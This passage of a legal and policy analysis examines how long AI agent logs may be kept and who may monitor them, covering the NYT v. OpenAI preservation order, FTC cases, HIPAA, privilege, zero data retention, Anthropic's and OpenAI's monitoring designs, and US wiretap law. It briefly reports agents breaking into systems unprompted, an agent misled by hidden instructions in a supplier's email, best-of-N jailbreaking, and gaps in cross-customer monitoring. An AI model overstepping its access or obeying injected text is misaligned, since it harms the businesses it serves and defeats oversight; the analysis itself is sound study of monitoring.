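The investigator can see the whole sequence only if logs are kept for at least as long as the sequence plus the delay before anyone discovers it. In this example, the sequence lasts 48 days. If the building company notices the missing money on day 90, the delay is 42 days and the developer needs at least 90 days of logs. A 30-day window is realistic, since it is OpenAI's default for its programming interface (API), but from day 79 it would contain no logs of the sequence.

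When an agent misbehaves without anyone's instruction, it may take longer for anyone to notice. People who lose money tend to complain, but if an agent quietly enters the wrong system, there may be no victim who knows about it. The break-ins by Claude models were discovered only through old transcripts, and a false note that an agent saves may not cause harm until weeks later.

Keeping logs longer is one remedy, but it may not be enough, because the developer still has to connect the requests, which is much harder if the fraudster uses five accounts. A monitor that scans each request as it arrives might catch the lookalike web address on day 36 without any stored history. The developer could also delete the text after 30 days and keep a short risk note on each request, which would be easier to defend under the GDPR. But the note would record only what seemed important at the time, and a list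 of suppliers would not have seemed important on day 0.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a company's deletion schedule, and in 2025 one did so for a large share of ChatGPT's users. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for its users, so its answers are evidence. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of them. The judge handling the exchange of evidence refused then to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted.

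Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) did not get a clear answer. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, she directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. The order applied even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, which the court excluded at a hearing on 27 May, or ChatGPT Edu. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because the order barred OpenAI from deleting records but did not require it to create any.

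OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused on 16 May. She was worried that the conversations left after users' deletions would not be a representative sample. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the conversations. If such users delete more than others do, the remaining conversations will understate the copying. Wang did not decide whether the burden on OpenAI was proportionate.

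In its objection to the district judge on 3 June, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had no evidence that anyone behaved this way. It already kept tens of billions of conversations, and the publishers had taken almost six months to propose a method of sampling them. Compliance would take months of engineering time, and OpenAI would have to break its promise to remove deleted conversations within 30 days. People had relied on that promise when they told ChatGPT about their finances, relationships and illnesses. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they might be infringing copyright.

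OpenAI was right that this was an inference rather than evidence. But nobody can recover a deleted conversation, so judges have reason to order preservation first, then examine the need and lift the order if there is none. A security team could make the same argument for keeping agent logs, but that argument alone would not justify keeping them under the GDPR.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended OpenAI's general preservation duty by agreement as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had identified, wherever the requests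 came from.

The parties agreed on the European exclusion between themselves, so no court decided whether the GDPR had allowed OpenAI to spend more than four months holding European conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. An American court order does not create a duty under EU or national law, so OpenAI would have needed the GDPR's exception for legal claims. That exception might cover conversations that reproduce news articles, but it is doubtful that it covers the rest of the deleted conversations. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, advises companies that American judges will not accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for destroying evidence, and will expect them to set the data aside instead.

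Much of the burden fell on users, because OpenAI kept conversations they had deleted and "temporary" ones that should have disappeared. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI began doing this in mid-May but did not tell users until 5 June. In October, OpenAI said it was still storing some data from April to September 2025, that only a small legal and security team could open it, and that it was not then handing the data over to the Times. In a separate dispute about the ordinary logs, the court upheld an order to produce 20 million de-identified conversations, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes.

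The order did very little for safety monitoring, because OpenAI could use the preserved conversations only to meet its legal obligations and so could not search them for misuse. It may also have reduced what developers can see in future. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reports that organisations were hurrying to adopt zero data retention agreements. That would be a rational response, since such an agreement was one of the few reliable ways to stay outside the order.

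In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content.

### Rite Aid and Drizly

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's storage limitation. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can act against unfair business practices, and it has treated careless handling of data as one. ICLE, the think tank that answered NIST's question about legal obstacles, argues that two FTC cases expose companies to liability both for monitoring too little and for keeping too much data.

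The first case concerned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system wrongly flagged customers, and employees followed or confronted some of them. In December 2023 the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy and tracking its false alarms. The settlement banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. ICLE reads the case as setting a minimum level of monitoring for companies that deploy AI.

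In 2020 a hacker took personal data about roughly 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol delivery service. The FTC's order, final in January 2023, required Drizly to destroy personal data it did not need and to limit what it collected. ICLE infers that a company that keeps large amounts of security data may also get into trouble.

These cases are compatible. The FTC also faulted Drizly for failing to monitor its network for unauthorised access, and made Rite Aid delete the images it had collected and algorithms built from them. In both cases it objected to poor supervision of a system and to storing data without good reason. A company can satisfy both demands if it logs what its agents do, writes down why it needs each kind of record and for how long, and deletes the records on time. Neither case concerned an AI agent's logs, and both ended in settlements that bind only the parties,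 including Drizly's chief executive.

ICLE is more persuasive about the uncertainty that remains. Neither case establishes whether 30 days is too short to keep an agent's logs or a year too long. Deleting logs too early causes harm that is spread out and hard to trace to the missing records, whereas keeping too much is a specific violation that somebody can take to court. A cautious company will therefore tend to delete logs early, even where the law would have allowed it to keep them longer. ICLE also expects companies to concentrate on records that a statute explicitly requires, which could leave out an agent's reasoning and any comparison of its behaviour between runs.

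Contracts can shorten the period further. ICLE gives the example of a software company whose agent works for many business customers. The company needs to compare runs over time and between customers to notice that the agent is gradually gaining access it should not have. But each customer's contract may set its own deletion date for its part of the same log, so the company can compare runs only as far back as the contracts allow.

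## Customers' duties of secrecy and the demand for zero data retention

Contracts restrict a developer's logs most tightly when the customer has a duty to keep other people's information secret. A hospital, bank or law firm that uses an AI agent sends the developer whatever the agent reads, and remains answerable to its patients or clients for what happens to that data. Some of these customers let the developer keep the data under strict terms. Others insist on zero data retention (ZDR), which leaves the developer with no log to search, even though no statute required it to delete one.

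US secrecy laws generally let customers share data with a supplier on certain conditions. Customers who demand that the supplier keep none of that data do so mostly because of promises they have made to others, and because they are cautious about rules that courts have barely begun to apply to AI.

### Patient records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a 1996 US law, binds most doctors, hospitals and health insurers. A hospital may give patient records to a company that works for it if the company signs a business associate agreement. The agreement lists what the company may do with the records and requires it to protect them and, if feasible, to return or destroy them when the contract ends. HIPAA does not require the company to delete a record immediately after processing it. Its security rules even require hospitals to be able to log and examine activity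 in the systems that hold electronic patient records.

Anthropic's API documentation, *API and data retention*, tells customers with health data to use an arrangement called HIPAA readiness and says they do not also need zero data retention. Under HIPAA readiness, Anthropic can keep data, which it protects with encryption, access controls and audit logs.

The law restricts what a developer can do with the records it keeps. As a business associate, the developer may use them for the hospital's purposes and, if the agreement allows it, for its own "proper management and administration". The developer could argue that this phrase covers looking for misuse of its model. The hospital's lawyers could reply that looking for hackers among all the developer's customers has little to do with serving the hospital, and remove the permission from the agreement.

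Some of the demand for ZDR came from the developers' own product terms. For example, Anthropic will cover Claude Code, its coding agent, under a business associate agreement for organisations on its enterprise plan, but those without a special HIPAA configuration need ZDR to be covered.

### Bank customers and bank examiners

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 governs how US financial companies handle their customers' personal financial information. A bank must generally let customers opt out before it shares this information with an unrelated company. It need not do so when the company helps process the customers' transactions, or when the sharing protects their records or prevents fraud. The recipient cannot then use the information for unrelated purposes. A US bank could therefore let a developer hold an agent log containing payment records for 30 days, as long as it chose the developer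 carefully, bound it by contract and checked on it.

Customers told Anthropic that adding another trusted holder of their data takes a lot of work. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that does so has to notify all its own customers and update its contracts with them. A payment company with thousands of business clients might reasonably refuse to do that for one AI model. Its reason would be its own promises to those clients rather than a statutory requirement, though a statute may have prompted the promises.

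Supervisory secrecy is stricter. When US regulators examine a bank, their reports, ratings and letters remain the regulators' property, and the bank may disclose them only with permission or under an exception. A Federal Reserve exception lets the bank disclose them to a service provider, such as a technology company, if the provider needs the information for its work and agrees in writing to use it only for that work. The bank must keep a record of what it disclosed.

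An agent can easily break these conditions by accident. If it opens an examination report while searching a shared drive for an old policy, the report goes to the developer in the next prompt, before anyone at the bank has decided to disclose it. ZDR leaves no copy for the developer's employees to open later, but it doesn't undo the disclosure.

Customers seem to have cared at least as much about who may open the copy as about where it was. Anthropic reports that many of them accepted human review of what an automated monitor flags, but wanted their own staff to do it. They mentioned privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, which only trained and cleared staff may see.

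### Lawyers and their clients

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, but the client can lose the privilege by sharing them with an outsider. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. This protection is harder to lose, because in general it ends only if the material is disclosed to the opponent or in a way likely to reach the opponent.

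In February 2026, in United States v. Heppner, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that neither protection covered documents that a fraud defendant had produced with the consumer version of Claude. The defendant had used Claude on his own initiative to work on his defence, and later gave the results to his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that the defendant could not expect confidentiality under a privacy policy that let Anthropic collect his prompts and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He indicated that the result might have been different if the lawyers had told their client to use Claude.

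The same month, in Warner v. Gilbarco, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a plaintiff who was representing herself to hand over material about her use of ChatGPT in the case. He treated ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not amount to disclosing her work to an opponent. In Morgan v. V2X, decided in March, a magistrate judge in Colorado restricted which AI tools the parties could put each other's confidential documents into. The provider had to be barred by contract from training on the documents or sharing them unnecessarily, and had to delete them on request. A ZDR agreement would largely meet those conditions, but an ordinary consumer account would probably fail them.

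None of these judges decided whether privilege is at risk when a developer keeps a law firm's prompts under a business contract. Law firms have stored client files with cloud companies for years without losing privilege, provided they took reasonable care. By that standard, 30 days of storage and access by a few authorised reviewers should be acceptable. But Rakoff gave weight to what the provider was free to do with the prompts, and a firm that misjudges the risk may lose a protection that belongs to its client. Firms therefore have good reason to ask for ZDR, even though no rule of privilege requires it.

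### What zero data retention leaves behind

A developer that offers zero data retention (ZDR) still processes everything the agent reads, and its automated classifiers check each request for signs of misuse. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results. If a session is flagged, the company may keep its prompts and answers for up to two years, even under a ZDR or HIPAA arrangement, according to its documentation. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

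Anthropic's ZDR arrangement covers ordinary requests to the model but not agents that Anthropic hosts, whose transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. If an agent runs code on Anthropic's machines, the data may stay there for up to 30 days. A customer that wants ZDR therefore has to run the harness itself, as the Frankfurt bank does on its engineer's laptop, and only the customer can have a full log.

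Checking one request at a time can still cover an agent's earlier steps, because each prompt repeats the earlier text of the run. A request late in the Frankfurt run would contain the customer records, the supplier's email and the failed login, so a classifier could judge them together. It could not connect them with a run from the week before or with another account.

### The 30-day rule of June 2026

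Anthropic had begun to reconsider ZDR by early April 2026. By then, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its staff had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners, and required 30 days of retention for both models on every platform. Organisations with ZDR could keep it for older models, but Anthropic's interface rejected their requests to the new ones until they turned retention on, which they could do for a single workspace.

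Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies retention by noting that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also stretch over many sessions, much like the invoice fraud that took five requests over 48 days.

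Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case supports Anthropic's claim that attacks cross sessions, but it does not establish that 30 days is the right retention period, or how many such attacks Anthropic would miss if it checked each request separately.

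By default, no Anthropic employee could read the data. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system had flagged it, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. For customers who bought the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the data stayed with the cloud provider.

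An anonymous web article, *Zero, with an asterisk*, reports that despite those limits, Microsoft, which resells Claude through its cloud, told its own employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work. An anonymous article is weak evidence for such a striking claim. If the report is true, Microsoft may have been protecting its own code and plans, which it could do without a secrecy statute.

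In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. The company still called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

### OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's change of course

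On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger but not the remedy, and promised to keep offering zero data retention while automated systems looked for dangerous patterns across conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios and other reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. The offer was for eligible business customers and did not change the consumer versions of ChatGPT.

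On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), under which customers store the monitoring data themselves. It had discussed the design with more than 100 customers, and its conversations included every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

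Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this arrangement as a temporary option that Anthropic can change or withdraw, including in response to misuse. The option was for customers' internal business applications, and companies that built products on Claude could offer it to their own business customers only on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic kept running the classifiers that check requests as they arrive. It later extended the option to Fable 5.2, which it released in November.

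Anthropic had suspended retention for some of its largest customers within weeks of calling it essential, and it did not yet have another way to connect those customers' requests. The company may have judged that known businesses using the models internally posed little risk. But OpenAI's offer had also made the retention rule more expensive to maintain, and Anthropic had named competitors as the main threat to the rule.

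Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November. It works on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. Eligible customers have to apply or wait for instructions, so the 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else.

Much less is known about OpenAI's system. The company planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but the paper does not appear to have come out by early December. It is also unclear how far the system has spread beyond its early customers.

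### How the two designs work

Under all three arrangements, an automated system examines the content of many requests together. The arrangements differ in who keeps the content and who follows up on an alert.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's own cloud account | On the customer's infrastructure; OpenAI is also developing storage of its own |
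| Who controls the encryption keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer |
| What the automated system examines | Up to 30 days of prompts and answers | A rolling window of prompts and answers | Patterns across related interactions |
| What the alert contains | A flag that can lead a reviewer to the conversation | A "Safety Case" without prompts or answers | Full details for the customer; only a category and severity for OpenAI |
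| Who investigates | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

With EFS, a request first passes through the model and the usual classifiers. The prompt and answer then go to the customer's storage, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. The monitor scans the stored traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. According to Pogorelec, it can also detect agents that go beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. When the monitor finds a pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can feed into its existing alarm system.

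On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs this monitor and keeps the data within its own environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay for their own storage and can't submit new batch jobs or use hosted agents.

The monitor can still read a customer's data when the customer controls the encryption key. According to Anthropic, the customer creates the key in its own cloud account and lets Anthropic use it, and the cloud provider's audit log records each use. The customer can therefore see when Anthropic's systems decrypt its data. It could presumably also withdraw the key, which would stop the monitor from reading the data.

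OpenAI's storage option is technically harder, because an automated system has to read text that OpenAI's staff have no key to. OpenAI's preview does not explain how it would do this. One likely method is confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data from the machine's own operator while a program works on it. A second technique, remote attestation, lets the customer verify which program is running. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, covers both techniques and lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. After an update, a customer that had verified the old version of the monitor would have to verify the new one.

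Encryption may not simplify the legal position much. US health regulators treat a company that stores encrypted patient records as a business associate even if it doesn't hold the key, so a hospital that chose OpenAI's storage would still need an agreement with OpenAI.

### What the developer gives up

Both designs allow better monitoring than the old form of ZDR, because a machine can connect requests that it previously saw only one at a time. But the developer loses most of the ability it has under the 30-day rule to examine requests itself.

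A customer's own staff may be better than the developer's reviewers at judging a single alert, because they know whether an apparent break-in was a security test their company had ordered. But they see far fewer attacks than the reviewers do. A developer that cannot read what its monitor flagged also has trouble finding out how often the monitor is wrong. Pogorelec notes that under EFS the conversations are not used to train classifiers, so a customer that clears a false alarm does not automatically help the next customer.

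The developer also cannot search old customer logs for a newly discovered kind of misbehaviour in the way that Anthropic searched its own test transcripts in July. The developer could update its automated monitor to detect the behaviour, but its researchers could not read customers' past runs to find out how it began.

Links between customers are also harder to see. Suppose a criminal steals credentials from five companies and uses each company's agent for one part of an attack. Each company stores only the record of its own part. OpenAI might notice five alerts of the same category in one week, but the alerts' category and severity would not show that all five agents had contacted the same web address. A monitor could compare coded versions of such details across customers, but neither company's announcement describes doing this.

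The designs work worst when the customer is the wrongdoer. A company that used its agent to break into a competitor would receive the alert about itself and would control the evidence. OpenAI at least gets a signal it can use to decide whether to act against an account. Anthropic's September announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer, but does not explain what happens if the customer ignores one. The danger is limited because only eligible organisations can use these arrangements, and the classifiers still check every request. At a large bank, a dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen password is a more likely culprit than the bank itself, and the bank would want to catch either.

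In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. He added that forensic work still has to be done under zero data retention, but by the customer. A week later Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

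That shift may help some investigations. The Stack reports that customers can store the EFS data under their own retention policies. A bank that can justify keeping logs for six months under privacy law could therefore reconstruct an attack whose records Anthropic would have deleted after 30 days. But a small company without a security team might never open its Safety Cases.

### The Frankfurt log under each arrangement

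German banks owe their customers secrecy mainly under contract, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) regulates how they use outside technology suppliers. Neither the duty of secrecy nor DORA forbids a US developer from holding an agent log. DORA requires the bank to list the developer in a register and to have a contract that covers matters such as where the developer processes the data and how the bank gets the data back. Like its US counterparts, the Frankfurt bank could accept 30 days of retention if it completed the paperwork and had a good enough reason under the GDPR.

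Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, the payment records of several hundred customers would be stored on servers outside the bank. If the monitor flagged the failed login, an Anthropic reviewer could open the run and recognise hidden instructions in the supplier's email, perhaps because the same text had appeared at another bank. But the reviewer would not know which of the bank's systems the engineer's agent was allowed to enter.

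With EFS, the records would stay in the bank's cloud account, and the bank's own security team would get the alert. The team could check the bank's list of permissions and then read the email, but it would not know about the other bank. The GDPR would still apply to the automated scan, though the bank could more easily show that it had limited access to the content.

EFS might well raise no alert, because it screens for serious misuse and one failed login by an engineer's agent may not qualify. The bank would need its own monitor, tuned to its own rules, to catch the small violations that can precede a large one.

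Under OpenAI's design, the bank would get much the same evidence, and OpenAI would also learn the type and severity of the problem. If OpenAI then suspended the account, the bank could appeal and offer the log as proof that a hacker had misled the agent. But it would first have to decide whether it may send its customers' payment records to a US company, whose employees would read them. The bank chose ZDR to avoid that disclosure.

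## Wiretap law: when reading an agent's messages counts as interception

The Frankfurt bank and its developer can agree on who stores the agent's log and who may open it, but the supplier in California is not part of that agreement. The supplier's staff replied to an email from the bank, and a model on a US company's servers read the reply. Wiretap laws protect people from outsiders who read or record their messages without permission, and in the United States, people whose messages were intercepted can sue.

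### The federal offence

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968, mainly with telephone taps and hidden microphones in mind, and extended it to email and other electronic messages in 1986. The main offence is in section 2511 of title 18, in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). A company commits it if:

- it acts intentionally, which does not require a bad motive;
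- it intercepts a communication, tries to, or gets someone else to do so;
- the communication is a spoken conversation, a phone call or an electronic message such as an email; and
- no exception applies.

Intercepting a communication means acquiring its contents with a device, and "contents" covers anything about its substance or meaning. The time of an email and the address it went to are generally not contents. Logging only an outline of each tool call therefore mostly avoids the offence, though a subject line or a search term might still count as contents. Section 2511 also lets a communications provider record that someone sent a message, to protect itself or its users from fraud and abuse.

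Anyone who uses or discloses a message's contents, knowing or having reason to know that they came from an illegal interception, commits a separate offence. The maximum prison sentence for either offence is five years. Victims can also sue, and a judge may award $10,000 or more without proof of loss.

A developer would be taking a risk by arguing that a program which scans messages "acquires" nothing until a person looks at the result. In 2013 Judge Lucy Koh, in California, allowed a federal wiretap claim to proceed against Google for scanning Gmail for advertising, even though the scanning was automated.

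### Messages in transit and in storage

The Wiretap Act applies while a message is on its way. In Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines (2002), an airline executive used other pilots' names to get into a pilot's private website. The federal appeals court for the western states held that he had not intercepted anything, because interception means acquiring a message while it is being transmitted, and the website's contents were already in storage.

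The Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits anyone from accessing a communications service without authorisation and obtaining messages stored there. It exempts the service's provider and users who authorise access to their own messages. In Fraser v. Nationwide (2003), another appeals court applied the provider exemption to an insurer that had searched a salesman's email on its own server. The Frankfurt bank could make the same argument about a mail system it runs itself. The Act has separate rules on when a provider may disclose stored messages to outsiders.

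Copying a message a fraction of a second after it arrives can still count as interception under the Wiretap Act. In United States v. Szymuszkiewicz (2010), a tax official had secretly set his supervisor's email program to forward him a copy of every message. The appeals court in Chicago upheld his conviction for interception. A monitor that copies each message on arrival is more like that forwarding rule than like an overnight search of a mailbox.

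ICLE argues that the distinction fits agents badly, because Congress wrote it for discrete messages, while agents produce continuous, replicated flows of data. The supplier's reply reaches the bank's mailbox once, but the harness may then send the same text to the developer dozens of times. Each prompt containing the email is a new transmission between the bank and the developer, even though the email's own transmission has ended.

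A developer could reduce its legal risk by scanning stored logs instead of live traffic, but it would then learn about a dangerous action only after the agent had taken it.

### Exceptions a monitor could use

Consent is the simplest exception. A company may intercept a message if the company is a party to it, or if one party has consented beforehand. The bank is a party to its agent's email, so it can consent in its contract with the developer, provided the contract describes the monitoring. Consent to scanning for misuse would not obviously cover a researcher who reads the same email to study the model.

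The consent exception does not apply if the interceptor's purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). Bleicher and Landis explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (2026) that the crime or tort must be independent of the interception. A developer looking for misuse will rarely have such a purpose. But plaintiffs argue that a breach of state privacy law is enough, which would let a strict state law override the more lenient federal rule.

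The provider exception allows employees of a communications service to intercept messages on its facilities when this is a necessary part of running the service or of protecting "the rights or property of the provider". The bank can probably rely on it for its own email system. The developer's position is weaker, because the email to the supplier travels over the bank's and the supplier's mail servers, not the developer's. The exception also protects only the provider's interests, so a developer that wanted to stop a fraud against a building company would have to argue that the misuse of its model harmed the developer too.

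An extra limit bars providers of public telephone service from monitoring calls at random, except to check the quality of the service. The limit applies to communications that carry a human voice, so it could affect a company that runs voice agents on its own phone service, but it does not affect the scanning of email.

The ordinary-course exception comes from the definition of a "device", which excludes equipment that a communications provider uses in the ordinary course of its business. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois relied on the exception to dismiss the claim in Lisota v. Heartland Dental, a case that Farley and Saladrigas (2026) describe in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*. A caller to a dental clinic had complained that RingCentral, which supplied the clinic's phone system, used AI to transcribe and summarise her call and analyse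 her mood. The judge found that the AI analysis was essential to what RingCentral sold, an "AI-powered business communications platform", but left the caller free to file a new claim.

Courts disagree about how broad this exception is. Some read it broadly, to cover anything a provider does for a legitimate business purpose, which would include most safety monitoring. Others read it narrowly and require some link between the interception and the service itself. Koh took a narrow view in the Gmail case. The Illinois judge did not have to choose, because RingCentral won on either reading. A developer could argue that it cannot responsibly offer an agent without checking for misuse, but it would first have to show that it provides a communications service, and a company whose model answers prompts may not.

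These exceptions are also hard to use early in a lawsuit, so a developer with a good defence could still spend years proving it. In June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed a Wiretap Act claim over data from Google's Chrome browser to continue. Mealey's *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026) reports that Google had not yet shown that users had consented or that an exemption applied.

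Two narrower provisions might help, but both have limits. One lets the owner of a computer authorise only government investigators, and people working under them, to intercept a trespasser's communications. It might apply to an agent that has broken into somebody's system. The other, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects monitoring "for cybersecurity purposes". ICLE considers it fragile because regulators have not clearly defined those purposes and Congress has repeatedly renewed the law for only short periods.

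### California's requirement that everyone consent

The federal Act needs the consent of one party. California's Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which dates from 1967, needs the consent of all of them. Three of its provisions matter most for monitoring:

- Section 631 prohibits reading a message in transit, or trying to learn its meaning, without the consent of all parties. According to the California Penal Code's *Penal Code section 631*, it covers messages sent from or received in California. It also covers anyone who uses the information or helps with the interception.
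- Section 632 prohibits recording a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. The California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) treats a communication as confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that one party wants to keep it among the parties.
- Section 632.7 prohibits recording calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone. As Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) point out in *The Wave Continues to Build*, the call need not be confidential.

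A party to a conversation cannot violate section 631 by eavesdropping on it, but can violate section 632 by recording it. According to Paul Hastings, the California Supreme Court has held that section 632.7 applies to parties as well as outsiders. Because section 631 also covers anyone who helps an eavesdropper, a bank that hires one to monitor its own conversations could be liable even though it was a party to them.

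California's law also has fewer exceptions for companies. Section 631 exempts telephone companies and public utilities when they act to run their services, but it has no comparable exception for an email provider or AI developer that wants to protect its service.

### The exposure for 10,000 messages

A person whom a violation has injured can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater, and need not prove any actual damages. If a developer unlawfully monitored 10,000 messages and each counted as one violation, the bill would be:

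10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

A developer with a large business might process that many messages in minutes. But an actual award could be far smaller, or there might be none:

- **Counting.** The developer would probably argue that a continuous monitor commits one violation against each person and not one for each message. If 400 people had written the 10,000 messages, this would reduce the total to $2 million.
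- **Class actions.** Few people would sue alone over an email. To sue as a group, they must show that their claims have enough in common. Koh refused to let the Gmail plaintiffs do so in 2014, because different users might have known about and consented to the scanning in different ways.
- **Harm.** Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, whatever the state statute allows.
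- **Constitutional limits.** In Wakefield v. ViSalus (2022), a case about marketing calls, a federal appeals court held that a very large total of statutory damages can be so disproportionate that it violates due process. The total there was $925 million.

Most defendants settle before a court decides what to award. Google agreed to pay $68 million over claims that its voice assistant had eavesdropped on users, and Mealey's *$68M Settlement For Google Assistant Eavesdropping Claims Gets Preliminary OK* (2026) reports that a judge gave preliminary approval in March. A company deciding whether to install a monitor still has to consider the $50 million, since it cannot know in advance which of these arguments will succeed.

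### Ambriz v. Google and Taylor v. ConverseNow

Plaintiffs filed at least a dozen complaints about AI customer-service systems in the federal court for Northern California between 2023 and July 2025, according to *Wiretap Suits Pit Old Privacy Laws Against New AI Technology* (Dissent, 2025), a blog's repost of a Bloomberg Law story.

Misael Ambriz, the named plaintiff in one of the earliest lawsuits, had called Verizon's customer service. Verizon used Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which can either answer calls itself or listen while a human employee talks, transcribe the call and suggest replies. Ambriz accused Google of eavesdropping. The court dismissed his first complaint in June 2024 because, as FBT Gibbons' *ChatBot or Not* explains, section 631 exempts telephone companies, such as Verizon, and their agents.

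The court let the case go ahead in February 2025, after the plaintiffs amended the complaint. According to *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI* (Cotter, 2026), Google's terms allowed it to use customers' data for its own purposes if the business that had hired it agreed. The court inferred from these terms that Google had the technical ability to do so, and considered that sufficient at this stage.

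The case is still at an early stage more than three years after it began. By June 2026 it concerned calls to Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon. Google asked the court to dismiss the third amended complaint, arguing that these companies had told callers that outside service providers would use the recordings, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). Google filed its final written argument on that motion on 10 September.

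Taylor v. ConverseNow began when Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a pizza and gave her name, address and credit card number to an automated voice. The voice was an AI assistant from ConverseNow, which handles calls for more than a thousand restaurants. Taylor said she had thought only Domino's was on the line.

In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss Taylor's case. Its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) treated ConverseNow as an outsider to the conversation because the company's website and privacy policy described how it used calls to improve its own products. ConverseNow argued that it could not have intercepted a call that Domino's had routed to it, but the court rejected this because callers believed they were talking to Domino's. The court had to assume Taylor's allegations were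 true, so the order does not establish what ConverseNow did.

### What a vendor could do and what it did

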